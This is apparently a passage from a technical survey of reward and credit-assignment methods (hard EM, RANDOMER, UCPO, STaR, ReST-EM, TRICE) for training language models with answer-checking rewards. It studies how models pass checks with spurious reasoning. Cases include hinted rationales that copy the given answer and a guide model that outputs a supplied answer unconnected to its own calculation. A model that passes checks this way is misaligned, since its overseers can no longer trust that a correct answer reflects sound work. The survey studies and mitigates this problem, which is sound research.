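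Preserving the base model's odds can also do harm. Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on 64 single-digit multiplications, using a checker that accepted the right answer and one chosen wrong answer for each. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one question, training without a penalty reduced the wrong answers' share of the probability on accepted answers from about 13% to 2.5%, because the same output earned no reward on the other questions. A strong penalty returned that share to the base model's level and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. They call the penalty "not a free defense". It helps only if the base model's mix of accepted responses is better than the one training would reach.

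### Popularity on its own: formal proofs

In most RLVR experiments, it's hard to separate the effect of popularity from that of spurious reasoning, because nobody has checked which accepted paths are sound. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, avoided this problem by using proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step. Every accepted proof does prove the formal statement, so differences in soundness can't explain a preference for some accepted proofs over others.

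He et al. trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a 2024 proof-writing model, with GRPO on 9,600 theorems, sampling 32 proofs per theorem. For the first 800 theorems, they ranked the sampled proofs by their probability under the starting model and checked which accepted ones had become more likely by the end of training. Training often raised the probability of accepted proofs that were already likely, but almost never raised that of the rarest ones. They call this *rank bias*. With 1 to 16 attempts per theorem, the trained model did better than the original, but with hundreds it did worse.

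He and colleagues give a different explanation from Lochab and colleagues. They note that the GRPO objective doesn't inherently favour likely proofs. GRPO stops pushing a sample once its probability has risen by a fixed proportion, and a rare proof can rise by that proportion while taking very little probability from the others. They therefore suspect that the optimizer causes the bias toward likely proofs. The two accounts may be compatible. A long proof rarely appears twice in a batch word for word, so repeated samples of the same text can't explain much. But common proofs resemble one another, so an update that favours one probably raises the others too, while a rare proof has fewer similar proofs in the batch to raise its probability.

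He and colleagues also tried making the base-model penalty five times as strong. This stopped the decline at large numbers of attempts but didn't substantially improve on the original model, and the rare proofs still didn't become more likely. The derivation above would predict this, since the penalty preserves the odds between accepted proofs and so doesn't favour rare ones.

### RANDOMER and the smoothing exponent

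Guu and colleagues proposed an algorithm called RANDOMER that addresses the loop by changing both which programs the search finds and how much credit each one gets.

The search builds on *beam search*, which writes several programs in parallel. At each step, beam search extends every partial program on its list (the beam) with every possible next token, then keeps only the most likely results, for example the top 32. When one program has nearly all the probability, random sampling would return it again and again, while beam search has to fill its other 31 places with different programs. But ordinary beam search still drops a sound program if its first few tokens look unlikely. For each place, RANDOMER therefore picks a random candidate with a small probability, such as 15%, and otherwise takes the most likely one remaining.

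The second change affects the credit weights. RANDOMER raises each path's marginal-likelihood weight, q(z), to a power β, the *smoothing exponent*, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

q_β(z) = q(z)^β / Σ q(z′)^β,

where the sum covers all accepted paths z′. With β = 1 the weights stay as they were, and with β = 0 every accepted path gets the same weight. For the field-goal question:

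| Path | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ (sound) | 6.7% | 16.2% | 33.3% |
| z₂ (spurious) | 66.7% | 51.3% | 33.3% |
| z₃ (spurious) | 26.7% | 32.5% | 33.3% |

One step of size 1 with equal weights raises the sound path's share of accepted probability from 6.7% to 7.6%, while the marginal-likelihood step lowered it to 4.8%. If the logits are independent, further equal-weight steps would move each of the three accepted paths towards a one-third share.

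Guu and colleagues tested RANDOMER on SCONE, a dataset with three parts, each using a different kind of small scene. SCENE has the people with coloured hats and shirts, ALCHEMY has instructions such as "mix" and "throw the rest out", and TANGRAMS has instructions such as "repeat step 3". Each part has about 3,700 training examples and 900 test examples, and each example has five instructions. An average example has at least 1,600 programs that produce the right final state. The table gives the percentage of test examples in which the model reached the correct state after all five instructions.

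| Method | ALCHEMY | TANGRAMS | SCENE |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 44.6 | 37.3 | 33.9 |
| Marginal likelihood with beam search | 47.3 | 32.2 | 32.5 |
| RANDOMER | 52.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 |

RANDOMER's gain over REINFORCE was largest on SCENE, where an instruction can identify a person by hat, shirt or position, so a program can easily select the right person by the wrong property. On TANGRAMS, where programs can refer to objects only by position, RANDOMER did no better than REINFORCE.

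Further tests separate the effects of the two changes. On SCENE, ordinary beam search with 32 places reached 20.1%. Adding the 15% randomness raised this to 33.5%, while expanding the ordinary beam to 128 places lowered it to 13.9%. So a wider search was no substitute for a less predictable one. Guu and colleagues then kept the random search fixed and varied β:

| Credit weights | ALCHEMY | TANGRAMS | SCENE |
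|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 (marginal likelihood) | 48.3 | 34.3 | 33.5 |
| β = 0.25 | 48.9 | 29.0 | 29.7 |
| β = 0 (equal) | 46.3 | 23.5 | 42.4 |

Equal weights raised accuracy considerably on SCENE but lowered it by even more on TANGRAMS. On SCENE, β = 0.25 did worse than either extreme, so accuracy did not rise steadily as the weights became more even. Each figure is the median of only five runs, so part of this pattern could be noise. Guu and colleagues suggest that low values of β help early in training, when the model's preferences are unreliable, but hurt later because the weights do not reflect what the model has learned. They propose raising β towards 1 as training proceeds.

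The accuracy figures don't show how each model spreads probability across programs, but one training example does. The instruction is to move the man in the purple shirt and red hat just to the right of the man in the red shirt and yellow hat. The model trained with marginal likelihood and ordinary beam search gave a probability of 0.887 to a single spurious program, which moves the second person to position 2. RANDOMER gave its most likely program a probability of only 0.122, and three of its five most likely accepted programs were correct. The marginal-likelihood model still had the higher pass rate on this example, which is the measure it was trained on. On test examples, it referred to people only by position, never by hat or shirt.

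Guu and colleagues also improved accuracy by giving the model the objects that the last few tokens of the program so far had picked out, instead of the tokens themselves. With marginal-likelihood weights, this raised accuracy on SCENE from 33.5% to 43.1%, slightly more than equal weights did. Their explanation is that if a program selects the right person by a spurious route, the model can still learn the remaining steps without tying them to that route. The new inputs limit how far a spurious choice spreads, but they don't change how training divides the credit.

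### Evening out the credit in language models

He and colleagues proposed an *unlikeliness reward* that favours rare proofs. It ranks all the samples for a theorem by probability and reduces the reward of accepted ones according to their rank. The most likely sample loses about a quarter of its reward, the rarest loses almost nothing, and rejected samples still get zero. On a theorem that nearly every sample proves, the most likely proofs can get less than the average reward, so training makes them less likely. This may explain why the number of different proofs fell at first and then recovered, while it kept falling under the other methods.

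He et al. counted how many of the 9,600 training theorems each version solved in a single pass, with 32 attempts at each. The untrained model solved 7,707 and standard GRPO solved 7,860. Adding the unlikeliness reward and the stronger penalty raised this to 8,023. Taking two or three gradient steps on each batch instead of one, with the stronger penalty but without the unlikeliness reward, gave about 8,007. They think the first step brings the common proofs up to GRPO's limit, so the later steps work on the rare ones. Using the reward with two steps per batch gave the best result, 8,065. The reward slightly reduced success with one or two attempts but substantially improved it with many.

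UCPO, the method that Lochab and colleagues propose, changes the objective itself. It maximizes log p minus a penalty for unequal probabilities among the accepted paths. If there are m accepted paths, each one's credit weight becomes

(1 − τ) × q(z) + τ/m,

where τ sets how far to move towards equal weights. With the value they used, τ = 0.2, the three accepted field-goal paths would get 12%, 60% and 28% of the credit. This is a milder correction than fully equal weights, but it raises the sound path's credit from 6.7% to 12%.

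A training run can't list every accepted path, so UCPO estimates the equal part from its accepted samples, weighting each by the inverse of its probability. Suppose five samples pass, four z₂ and one z₁. GRPO gives the z₁ sample 20% of the credit, and UCPO gives it 30%. But the probabilities of two 3,000-token solutions can differ by an enormous factor, so if UCPO applies this formula to whole solutions, nearly all of the equal part may go to the least likely sample.

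Lochab and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 competition-style mathematics problems, with no penalty for diverging from the base model. The table shows averages, in per cent, over five sets of test problems.

| Model | GRPO pass@1 | UCPO pass@1 | GRPO pass@64 | UCPO pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 | 39.7 | 74.8 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 | 47.6 | 79.7 | 83.3 |
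| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 | 33.9 | 68.4 | 73.2 |

Every model solved more problems when it had 64 attempts. Single-attempt accuracy stayed about the same for the larger models and fell by two points for the smallest. The largest gain was for Qwen2.5-7B on the 2024 AIME, from 43.3% to 56.7%, or four more questions out of 30.

Lochab and colleagues also measured variety directly, as the share of equations in an accepted solution that appeared in no other accepted solution to the same problem. The average rose from 0.182 under GRPO to 0.215 under UCPO. An ordinary bonus for randomness did worse than GRPO on this measure. That bonus rewards spreading probability over all outputs, and in the toy model some of the probability went to wrong answers. UCPO spreads probability only among solutions that the checker accepts. But Lochab and colleagues counted any accepted solution as correct, and they didn't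 test whether the additional solutions were sound. An unusual equation could come from a second valid method or from a new mistake that happened to cancel out.

Sinha and colleagues take a similar approach, dividing each sample's reward by how often its outcome appears in the batch. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, GRPO settled on one region, while their version found all four. If "outcome" means the final answer, then z₁, z₂ and z₃ all have the same outcome, 4, and their rewards are divided by the same number. The sound path therefore gains nothing unless the method distinguishes between derivations.

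### What equal credit rewards

Lochab and colleagues argue formally for giving every accepted path the same probability. If some accepted paths stop working after training, and nobody knows in advance which ones, equal probabilities minimize the worst-case loss. For example, if a change in the data broke both spurious field-goal equations, a model with equal probabilities would still be right a third of the time, compared with 6.7% for a model that had kept the base model's odds.

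The guarantee is much weaker when almost every accepted path is spurious. If one of the 1,600 accepted programs for a SCONE example is sound, equal weights give it 0.06% of the credit. Spurious paths can still receive most of the credit if they outnumber the sound ones. Whether the sound path benefits depends on its rank. Under equal weights with independent logits, a path becomes more probable relative to every likelier accepted path and less probable relative to every rarer one. In the field-goal example, z₁ gains because it is the rarest of the three. A sound program that already held 1% of the accepted probability among 1,600 would lose most of that share to rarer spurious programs.

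It is risky to assume that an unusual derivation deserves more credit. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sampled 64 responses to each question in MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from a model with 3 billion parameters. Frequent answers were mostly correct, and rare ones were mostly wrong. This is indirect evidence, because it compares different answers to a question rather than different paths to the same answer. When a model already prefers the sound path, the feedback loop reinforces that path, and evening out the credit reduces its advantage.

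The formal-proof results are a poor guide to ordinary RLVR. Every accepted formal proof is sound, so promoting a rare one carries no risk of teaching bad reasoning. When only the final answer is checked, the same reward would promote a rare lucky guess as strongly as a rare valid method.

RANDOMER could spread credit only over the programs its search had found, not all 1,600. If a search finds 20 accepted programs and one is sound, equal weights give that program 5% of the credit, about 80 times what it would get from a complete list. If the search misses the sound program, it gets no credit. Guu and colleagues relied on other training examples to favor the sound program, since sound programs for different instructions give "yellow hat" the same meaning and spurious ones mostly don't.

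## Hard EM trains on the likeliest accepted path

Spreading the credit helps a sound path that starts behind, but concentrating it should work better if the sound path is already ahead. Hard EM gives all of a question's credit to the accepted path to which the model currently assigns the highest probability. EM stands for expectation-maximization, a family of methods that alternate between guessing something hidden, in this case the path, and updating the model as if the guess were right. Unlike hard EM, ordinary EM divides the credit among the accepted paths in the same proportions as marginal likelihood.

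### The algorithm

Min and colleagues used hard EM for question answering. Before training, their program lists the solutions it can find that give the known answer. Training then repeats two steps:

1. Compute the current model's probability for each solution on the list and pick the likeliest.
2. Take a gradient step that makes this solution more likely, as if a person had labelled it correct.

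The pick can change from one pass over the data to the next, because the model changes. The objective is marginal likelihood with the sum replaced by a maximum:

- marginal likelihood: log Σ P(z | x), summed over the accepted paths
- hard EM: log max P(z | x), taken over the same paths

The gradient of a maximum is the gradient of its largest term, so the likeliest accepted path has a credit weight of 1 and every other path has 0. The weights in RANDOMER approach these same values as its smoothing exponent β increases without limit.

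Min and colleagues give two reasons for training on the likeliest accepted path. First, marginal likelihood is the same however probability is divided among the accepted paths, even though most of them are usually spurious. Second, it measures the total probability of the accepted paths, whereas their models answer with the single likeliest path. Suppose three accepted equations each have a probability of 0.2 and one wrong equation has 0.4. The pass rate is 60%, but a model that always outputs its likeliest equation gets the question wrong. The second reason matters less for a language model that samples its answers.

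Hard EM's objective doesn't favour sound paths either. It reaches its maximum when any one accepted path, sound or spurious, has all the probability.

### One step on the field-goal question

In the four-path example, the likeliest accepted path is z₂, the spurious 41 − 37, which has probability 0.20. The table compares a step of size 1 under each rule, again with a separate logit for each path.

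| | Before | After a marginal-likelihood step | After a hard EM step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 30.0% | 55.7% | 60.8% |
| Probability of z₁ (sound) | 2.0% | 2.7% | 2.2% |
| Probability of z₂ (spurious) | 20.0% | 40.7% | 50.2% |
| z₁ as a share of accepted probability | 6.7% | 4.8% | 3.6% |

Hard EM lowers the logits of z₁ and z₃, just as it lowers the wrong path's. The probability of z₁ rises slightly only because z₄ loses so much probability.

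If z₁ and z₂ swapped starting probabilities, the sound path would begin with 66.7% of the accepted probability. One hard EM step would raise this to 82.6%, compared with 73.1% for marginal likelihood. To reinforce the sound path, hard EM therefore needs a model that already makes it the most likely accepted path, or one that will soon do so through training on other questions.

Min and colleagues show an example of the second case. A question asks how many sports in a list are in the Asian Games but not the Olympics. The correct equation is 34 − 24, but "eight + two" also gives the answer, 10. After 1,000 steps of hard EM, "eight + two" was the most likely accepted equation. By 2,000 steps, 34 − 24 had overtaken it, and it was still ahead at 32,000. Under marginal likelihood, "eight + two" was still ahead at 8,000 steps. With independent logits, neither rule could have reversed the order,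 so training on other questions presumably caused the reversal. This is a single example that Min and colleagues chose as an illustration.

### Results on six datasets

The method requires listing the solutions in advance. For DROP, the dataset with the field-goal question, Min and colleagues' two-number equations cover 93% of the development questions. For WikiSQL, where the model writes database queries about a table, they listed simple queries with up to three conditions, which cover 99%. Nobody can list every chain of thought that reaches an answer, so later methods such as STaR sample them from the model.

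In the other four datasets, a solution is a place in a document where the answer appears. One question is "Which composer did the pianist Clara Wieck marry in 1840?" The document mentions Robert Schumann six times, but only the fourth mention, which calls him her husband, answers the question.

The table gives the number of accepted solutions per training question and the models' scores. The scores in the first two rows measure overlap with the correct answer, and the rest are the percentage of answers that were correct. The DROP scores are for development questions with numerical answers, and the others are for test questions.

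| Dataset | Solutions per question: mean | Median | Marginal likelihood | Hard EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2.7 | 2 | 65.5 | 67.1 |
| NarrativeQA | 4.3 | 5 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| TriviaQA-Open | 6.7 | 4 | 47.4 | 50.9 |
| Natural Questions-Open | 1.8 | 1 | 25.8 | 28.1 |
| DROP with BERT | 8.2 | 3 | 39.7 | 52.8 |
| DROP with QANet | 8.2 | 3 | 43.8 | 45.0 |
| WikiSQL | 346.1 | 5 | 70.5 | 83.9 |

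Hard EM did better in every comparison, but by more than four points in only two. On WikiSQL, it came close to the 86.2% that the same model, SQLova, reached when trained on human-annotated queries. On DROP, the gain was 13 points with BERT, a network that Google pretrained on a large body of text, and about one point with QANet, an older design without that pretraining. The two DROP models could use different arithmetic operations, so their gains are only roughly comparable.

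Marginal likelihood can score higher on DROP than it did with BERT. *Chaining Simultaneous Thoughts for Numerical Reasoning* (Shao, Huang and Huang, 2022) used it to train a newer model on the same numerical questions and reached 78.1. The paper didn't test hard EM on them, so a gap between the two objectives may remain, but most of BERT's shortfall came from something other than the objective.

Other researchers, Shao, Shang and colleagues (2021), repeated the main results in *A Mutual Information Maximization Approach for the Spurious Solution Problem*. They got 84.1% on WikiSQL with hard EM. On DROP's numerical questions, using a different model, they scored 68.7 with hard EM and 55.6 with marginal likelihood. But on WebQuestions, where the median question has 36 accepted solutions, hard EM scored slightly lower than marginal likelihood, 18.0% to 18.4%.

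### An earlier test found no advantage

A year before Min and colleagues' paper, *Memory Augmented Policy Optimization for Program Synthesis and Semantic Parsing* (Liang, Norouzi and colleagues, 2018) compared several ways of dividing credit on WikiSQL and on WikiTableQuestions, a harder set of questions about tables. Each figure is the average accuracy of five runs on the development set, in per cent.

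| Credit rule | WikiTableQuestions | WikiSQL |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional (marginal likelihood) | 39.7 | 70.7 |
| All to the likeliest (hard EM) | 39.3 | 70.2 |
| Equal | 36.8 | 70.1 |

Hard EM did no better than marginal likelihood on either dataset. On WikiSQL, the three rules were within a point of one another.

These rows use another model, so the difference between the 70.2 and Min and colleagues' hard EM score can't all be credited to the training method. Liang and colleagues used an LSTM, an older kind of network, and the only pretrained part was a fixed set of word vectors, while SQLova is built on BERT. The candidates also came from different places. Min and colleagues describe the earlier method as choosing from a beam of candidates that it recomputed at each update. In Liang and colleagues' own account, the candidates came from a memory of successful programs. A random search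 filled this memory before training, and further search kept adding to it. For WikiSQL, the first search tried 1,000 programs per question, and training used only the five best in memory.

Min and colleagues credit their result to both the precomputed list and the hard updates. The list alone can't explain it, because marginal likelihood with the same list and the same BERT-based model scored 70.6% on the development set, almost exactly what the LSTM had scored. The better model and fuller list improved the score only when training concentrated credit on the likeliest path.

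### Larger and noisier lists

When a question has only one accepted path, the sum and the maximum are equal, so the two objectives give identical updates. At least half of the training questions in Natural Questions-Open have only one accepted path. If the list includes the sound path, these questions work like labelled examples and can teach the model which paths to prefer on ambiguous questions.

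To test the effect of list size, Min and colleagues trained on five subsets of WikiSQL, each with 10,000 questions. The average list length ranged from 3 queries in one subset to 300 in another. Hard EM beat marginal likelihood in every subset, and by a wider margin in those averaging more than 3 queries. Typical lists were shorter than the averages suggest, with a median of 66 queries in the subset that averaged 300.

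They also made the lists noisier by adding passages that overlapped less with the answer. NarrativeQA's answers are free-form, so the original lists contained only the passages with the most overlap. The additions increased the average list from 4.3 passages to 7.1. The score for marginal likelihood fell from 56.1 to 51.1, while the score for hard EM fell only from 58.8 to 58.0. Hard EM gives an added passage credit only if the model rates it most likely, whereas marginal likelihood gives some credit to all of them.

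That protection has a limit, as Shao, Shang and colleagues found when they trained SQLova on the 10,000 WikiSQL questions with the longest lists, which averaged 1,555 queries. With hard EM, fewer than 14% of the model's queries matched the annotated ones. They reached about 46% on the same data by adding a second model that tried to reconstruct the question from each query and helped to choose among them, so the lists did not account for the low score. Switching to a different pretrained network, a version of BART, didn't solve the problem either. When asked to pick the annotated query from up to ten accepted ones, it did about as well as SQLova, which was right about 62% of the time.

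One variant of hard EM skips a question until the model assigns a high enough probability to the most likely accepted path. On the full WikiSQL training set, it matched ordinary hard EM on the test questions but did worse on the hard subset. The threshold can't help much if the model assigns high probability to the wrong queries.

### Whether the right answers had sound derivations

A model can score higher without reaching more answers through correct solutions, so Min and colleagues read 50 development examples each from NarrativeQA and DROP. Among the right answers, 98% on NarrativeQA and 92% on DROP came from the correct solution.

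WikiSQL allows a larger check because people have written a query for every question. Of 8,421 development questions, the model got 7,110 right, and 6,296 of those queries (88.5%) matched the annotated query exactly. Some of the other 814 were also sound. For one question about Canberra, the table had two columns naming the capital, one in English and one in the local language, and either was valid. For another question, the annotated query took the minimum of a set of episode numbers, which the question didn't ask for. But one of the model's queries looked up a battleship by the date of its battle without checking the type of ship, and returned the right name only because no other kind of ship in the table had that date.

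These high rates show that hard EM's right answers were mostly sound. Nobody published the same checks for the models trained with marginal likelihood, so it is unclear how much of this soundness came from hard EM. Min and colleagues did measure how concentrated the probability was under both methods. On DROP, 59% of accepted equations had a probability below one in a thousand under hard EM, compared with 36% under marginal likelihood. A model that had settled on spurious equations could produce the same concentration.

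Shao, Shang and colleagues examined 50 harder DROP questions on which three training methods all gave the right answer but used different solutions. Hard EM's solution was correct for only 10% of the questions, compared with 58% for the researchers' own method. Choosing questions where the methods disagree makes all the rates look worse than they are overall, so this doesn't contradict the 92%. The result does suggest that when paths are hard to tell apart, the model's own ranking is a poor guide to which one is correct.

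### Spreading the credit first

Early in training, the model's ranking of the accepted paths can be close to arbitrary, and hard EM would train on whichever path ranked first. To keep the model from locking in these early choices, Min and colleagues mixed in some marginal likelihood, a technique they call *annealing*.

The formula they print reverses this order. In both the main text and the appendix, training step t uses marginal likelihood with probability min(t/τ, 1) and hard EM otherwise, where τ is a setting such as 10,000 steps. Training would thus begin with hard EM and end with only marginal likelihood. The formula probably swaps the two objectives by mistake. Shao, Huang and Huang say they follow Min and colleagues, but they use marginal likelihood for the first τ steps and hard EM afterwards. Shao, Shang and colleagues repeat the printed formula, with a cap of 0.8 instead of 1.

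The effect of annealing varied. On DROP with BERT, the best setting raised accuracy from 52.3% to 52.8%, and two others lowered it slightly. On a dataset that Min and colleagues label TriviaQA, annealing raised the score from 55.8 to 58.1. However, the scores and the best τ match their main results for NarrativeQA. If the dataset was NarrativeQA, hard EM without annealing only matched marginal likelihood, and the whole gain came from mixing the two objectives. They did not use annealing on WikiSQL.

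Shao, Huang and Huang tested spreading first and concentrating later by training with marginal likelihood before switching to hard EM. On MathQA, a set of exam-style mathematics problems, this warm-up raised hard EM's accuracy from 82.1% to between 82.6% and 82.9%, depending on its length. On SVAMP, a set of altered school word problems, it raised accuracy from 47.1% to between 47.8% and 48.8%, but marginal likelihood alone reached 49.6%. The training data included the correct equation, and the hidden choice was where to place its steps in a graph. None of the competing paths was spurious, so these small gains support the schedule as a training method but are little evidence that it helps models find sound reasoning.

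### A middle course

Wang, Lapata and Titov (2021), in *Learning from Executions for Semantic Parsing*, proposed a rule between marginal likelihood and hard EM, called sparse marginal likelihood. It gives credit to a few paths near the top and none to the rest. The weight of an accepted path is

q(z) = max(log P(z | x) − t, 0),

where the threshold t makes the weights add up to 1. No weight can exceed 1, so t is never more than 1 below the top path's log-probability. It follows that a path gets nothing if it is less than about 37% (1/e) as likely as the leader. For the field-goal question:

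| Path | Marginal likelihood | Sparse marginal likelihood | Hard EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ (sound) | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| z₂ (spurious) | 66.7% | 95.8% | 100% |
| z₃ (spurious) | 26.7% | 4.2% | 0% |

When one path is much more likely than the others, the rule is almost the same as hard EM, and it doesn't help a sound path that starts out much less likely. But if several paths are equally likely, they get equal credit, so the model isn't trained on an arbitrary choice among them.

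Wang and colleagues tested it on a different problem, in which 30% of the questions came with the correct query and the rest had neither a query nor an answer. For those, the training program accepted any query that ran and returned something. This is a much weaker check than comparing the result with a known answer. For example, a query that returns every three-star restaurant would pass for a request to list three-star Thai restaurants.

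Training on the labelled questions alone gave an average accuracy of 68.5% across the eight subject areas of the Overnight dataset. Adding the unlabelled questions raised this to 68.9% with proportional credit for every accepted query found by beam search, 70.3% with training on only the most likely one, and 72.7% with sparse marginal likelihood. On GeoQuery, a set of questions about US geography, these three rules scored 61.3%, 64.2% and 67.4%, respectively.

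Part of such a gain may be possible without choosing among accepted queries. Two other rules from Wang and colleagues, which move probability away from queries that fail, scored 71.7% and 71.8% on Overnight. All of these methods started with a model already trained on labelled examples, which they found crucial. Wang and colleagues left testing these methods on questions with known answers to future work.

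### Why concentrating won here and spreading won on SCENE

On SCENE, the part of SCONE with people in coloured hats and shirts, Guu and colleagues raised accuracy by giving every accepted program the same credit. Min and colleagues raised accuracy on a different task by giving all the credit to the likeliest accepted path. The results probably differ because the model's likeliest path was sound much more often on the second task. This is an inference, since neither group tried the other's rule on its own task.

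The lists were short. Half of the DROP training questions had at most three accepted equations, and half of the WikiSQL questions had at most five queries, while the average SCONE example had at least 1,600 accepted programs. The lists also nearly always included a sound path, whereas Guu and colleagues had to search for one with the model they were training.

The models also started with different knowledge. BERT had learned a great deal about language before question-answering training, so it could plausibly connect "longest field goal" with the right number in the passage. Guu and colleagues' model began with pretrained word vectors but had not learned to connect phrases such as "yellow hat" to programs. At first it mostly assigned the highest probability to the shortest programs, and concentrating the credit on those would have kept their probability high.

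Several results above fit this account. Hard EM gained little with QANet and nothing with the LSTM, which both lacked BERT's pretraining. Even with a pretrained model, it produced few correct queries once the lists grew to 1,555 entries, so pretraining doesn't seem to be enough when the lists are long.

Other results fit less well with the idea that starting from scratch is enough to favour equal credit. Liang and colleagues trained from scratch, but equal credit came last on WikiTableQuestions, 2.5 points behind hard EM. It also lowered accuracy on TANGRAMS, where the model had no more experience than on SCENE. SCENE may be unusual because its programs have so many ways to pick out the same person.

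## Training on rationales the model samples itself

Min and colleagues listed candidate equations and queries in advance, but there are too many possible chains of thought to list. From 2022, researchers had language models write candidate chains of thought, which they called *rationales*, and trained the models on the ones that ended in the right answer. Like earlier methods, these methods had to either spread credit across the accepted rationales or concentrate it on some of them.

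### STaR

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, introduced the Self-Taught Reasoner. It starts with a pretrained model, a set of questions with known answers, and about ten worked examples to put in the prompt. Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes one rationale and answer for each question, taking the most probable token every time (*greedy decoding*).
2. The program keeps the rationales that end in the right answer.
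3. For each question the model got wrong, the program adds the right answer to the prompt as a hint and asks for a rationale again. It keeps the new rationale if it ends in that answer. Zelikman and colleagues call this step *rationalization*.
4. A fresh copy of the original model trains on everything kept, without the hints. The next round samples from this new model.

The STaR experiments used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday life, GPT-J scored 60.0% when trained on answers alone. STaR raised this to 68.8% without rationalization and 72.5% with it. GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger, scored 73.0% when trained on answers alone. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, GPT-J scored 5.8% when trained on answers alone and 10.7% with STaR.

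Zelikman and colleagues derive STaR as an approximation to expected reward, since discarding failed rationales has the same effect as giving them a reward of 0. Greedy decoding makes the approximation rough. Each solved question contributes only its greedy rationale, which gets all of that question's credit, much as in hard EM. But hard EM selects the most likely path among those that are accepted, whereas STaR's first two steps train on the greedy path only if it is accepted. On the field-goal question, greedy decoding gives the wrong equation, 40 − 37, so the question contributes nothing until the model is given the hint.

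As an alternative, Zelikman and colleagues tried drawing more samples with more randomness, but this led to worse models. It produced more right answers with wrong reasoning, and training on those hurt generalization. On addition problems, the written steps became meaningless and the model stopped improving.

### How a hint can produce a spurious path

Giving the model a hint weakens the check on the final answer. Without a hint, the check filters out some bad reasoning, because bad reasoning often leads to a wrong answer. But a model with a hint can copy the answer from the prompt and pass with almost any reasoning. Training then removes the hint, so the model learns to write the same reasoning from the question alone, even if it made sense only when the answer was already known. The program also gives hints only on questions the model has just failed, where it is least likely to have a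 sound method.

Suppose the hint "4" makes the model write only accepted equations for the field-goal question, without changing their relative odds. Greedy decoding then returns the spurious 41 − 37, because it has two thirds of the probability among accepted equations.

Zelikman and colleagues give a cruder example, from runs in which the model also saw some hints during training. The model was asked where Billy might have waited for his wife to arrive from France. It wrote that an airport is a place where people can wait for flights, then concluded that the answer was the train station. This matched the stored answer, so the rationale passed the answer check.

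In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) tried rationalization in preliminary experiments and dropped it. They report, without figures, that it led to substantially more solutions with a correct answer but incorrect reasoning.

Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) had the same problem in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* when they trained a second model, the guide, to propose rationales after seeing the answer. They had hoped the guide would reason backwards from the answer, but it learned to imitate the ordinary model until the end and then give the right answer. In one run, the KL divergence between the two models was about 0.61 over the reasoning and 42.5 over the final answer. In one example, the guide calculates that a house-flipper lost $10,000 and then gives his profit as $70,000, the answer it had been given.

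Hints helped on some tasks. In the addition experiment, one round of STaR with rationalization raised accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32%. Rationales for addition follow a fixed digit-by-digit layout, so the model has less freedom to invent steps. On GSM8K, hinted rationales covered only 0.5% of the training questions and raised accuracy by 0.6 percentage points.

There is also some evidence that STaR, trained without rationalization, produced better rationales than the original model. Twenty crowdworkers ranked rationales for questions that both models had answered correctly, and were 30% more likely to rank STaR's above the original model's. They preferred STaR's rationales to human-written ones by an even wider margin, which Zelikman and colleagues attributed to the poor quality of the human-written set, so the rankings are a weak measure of soundness.

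### Many samples per question

Singh and colleagues' own method, ReST-EM, replaces the single greedy rationale with many random samples. The model writes 32 solutions to each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems. The program keeps up to 10 correct solutions per problem, fine-tunes the original model on them, and repeats this a few times. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, an earlier method, amounts to one round of this process.

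The "EM" in ReST-EM is ordinary expectation-maximization, applied to the logarithm of the pass rate, p. In theory, it fits the model to the accepted paths with their marginal-likelihood weights. But ReST-EM doesn't divide by p, so a question's influence depends on how many accepted solutions it contributes, which is 32p on average until the cap of 10 applies. Questions with pass rates below about 30% therefore count roughly in proportion to p, as under expected reward, while easier questions count about equally, as under marginal likelihood.

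Fitting a fixed set of samples also changes the feedback loop. The small gradient steps of reinforcement learning steadily widen z₂'s lead over z₁. But if each path has its own logit and the model fits a very large sample perfectly, it reproduces the proportions of the accepted paths, so the sound path z₁ keeps its 6.7% share and the spurious z₂ its 66.7% in every round. With only 32 samples, z₁ is missing from the data 52% of the time, and the next model then gets no training on it. Singh and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes common paths even more common.

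Google's PaLM 2 models gained about 6 points of accuracy on MATH after training on solutions they had sampled themselves, and they did better than models trained on human-written solutions. They still did better when both training sets had one solution per question for the same 5,000 or so questions. On a set of programming problems, most of the gain came in the first round of training, and a second round lowered test accuracy, probably because of overfitting.

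These scores count final answers or passed test cases. Singh and colleagues also graded their larger model by hand on a Hungarian school-leaving exam, using the examiners' rubric, and it beat every other model in the comparison except GPT-4. A model that had mostly learned reasoning that reaches correct answers by coincidence would probably not do this well, but one exam is weak evidence of how many of the 10 solutions per problem were sound.

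### TRICE and the posterior over rationales

Phan and colleagues try to maximize marginal likelihood directly. They start from the *posterior* over rationales, the probability that the model wrote a particular rationale given that it reached the right answer. These probabilities are the marginal-likelihood credit weights, so training on one rationale drawn from the posterior gives the right update on average. Drawing one is difficult for hard questions because most samples fail.

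The TRICE method stores one rationale per question. Each time a question comes up, the model writes a new rationale, which replaces the stored one if it reaches the right answer. A gradient step then makes whichever rationale is now stored more likely, provided it is correct.

This accept-or-keep rule is a simple case of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard sampling method. A newly accepted rationale is a draw from the current posterior, and a kept one is a draw from a slightly older posterior. The method works well as long as the model changes slowly compared with the stored rationales. A question with a pass rate of 30% gets a new rationale about every 3.3 visits, and one with a pass rate of 1% about every 100.

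Hard questions thus stay in training at full weight, as marginal likelihood requires. But bad rationales can also stay in the memory. On one benchmark, Phan and colleagues initially filled the memory with rationales the model generated after seeing the answers. If such a hint produces a spurious rationale for a question with a 1% pass rate, TRICE may reinforce it for around 100 visits before the model answers correctly without the hint and the new rationale replaces it.

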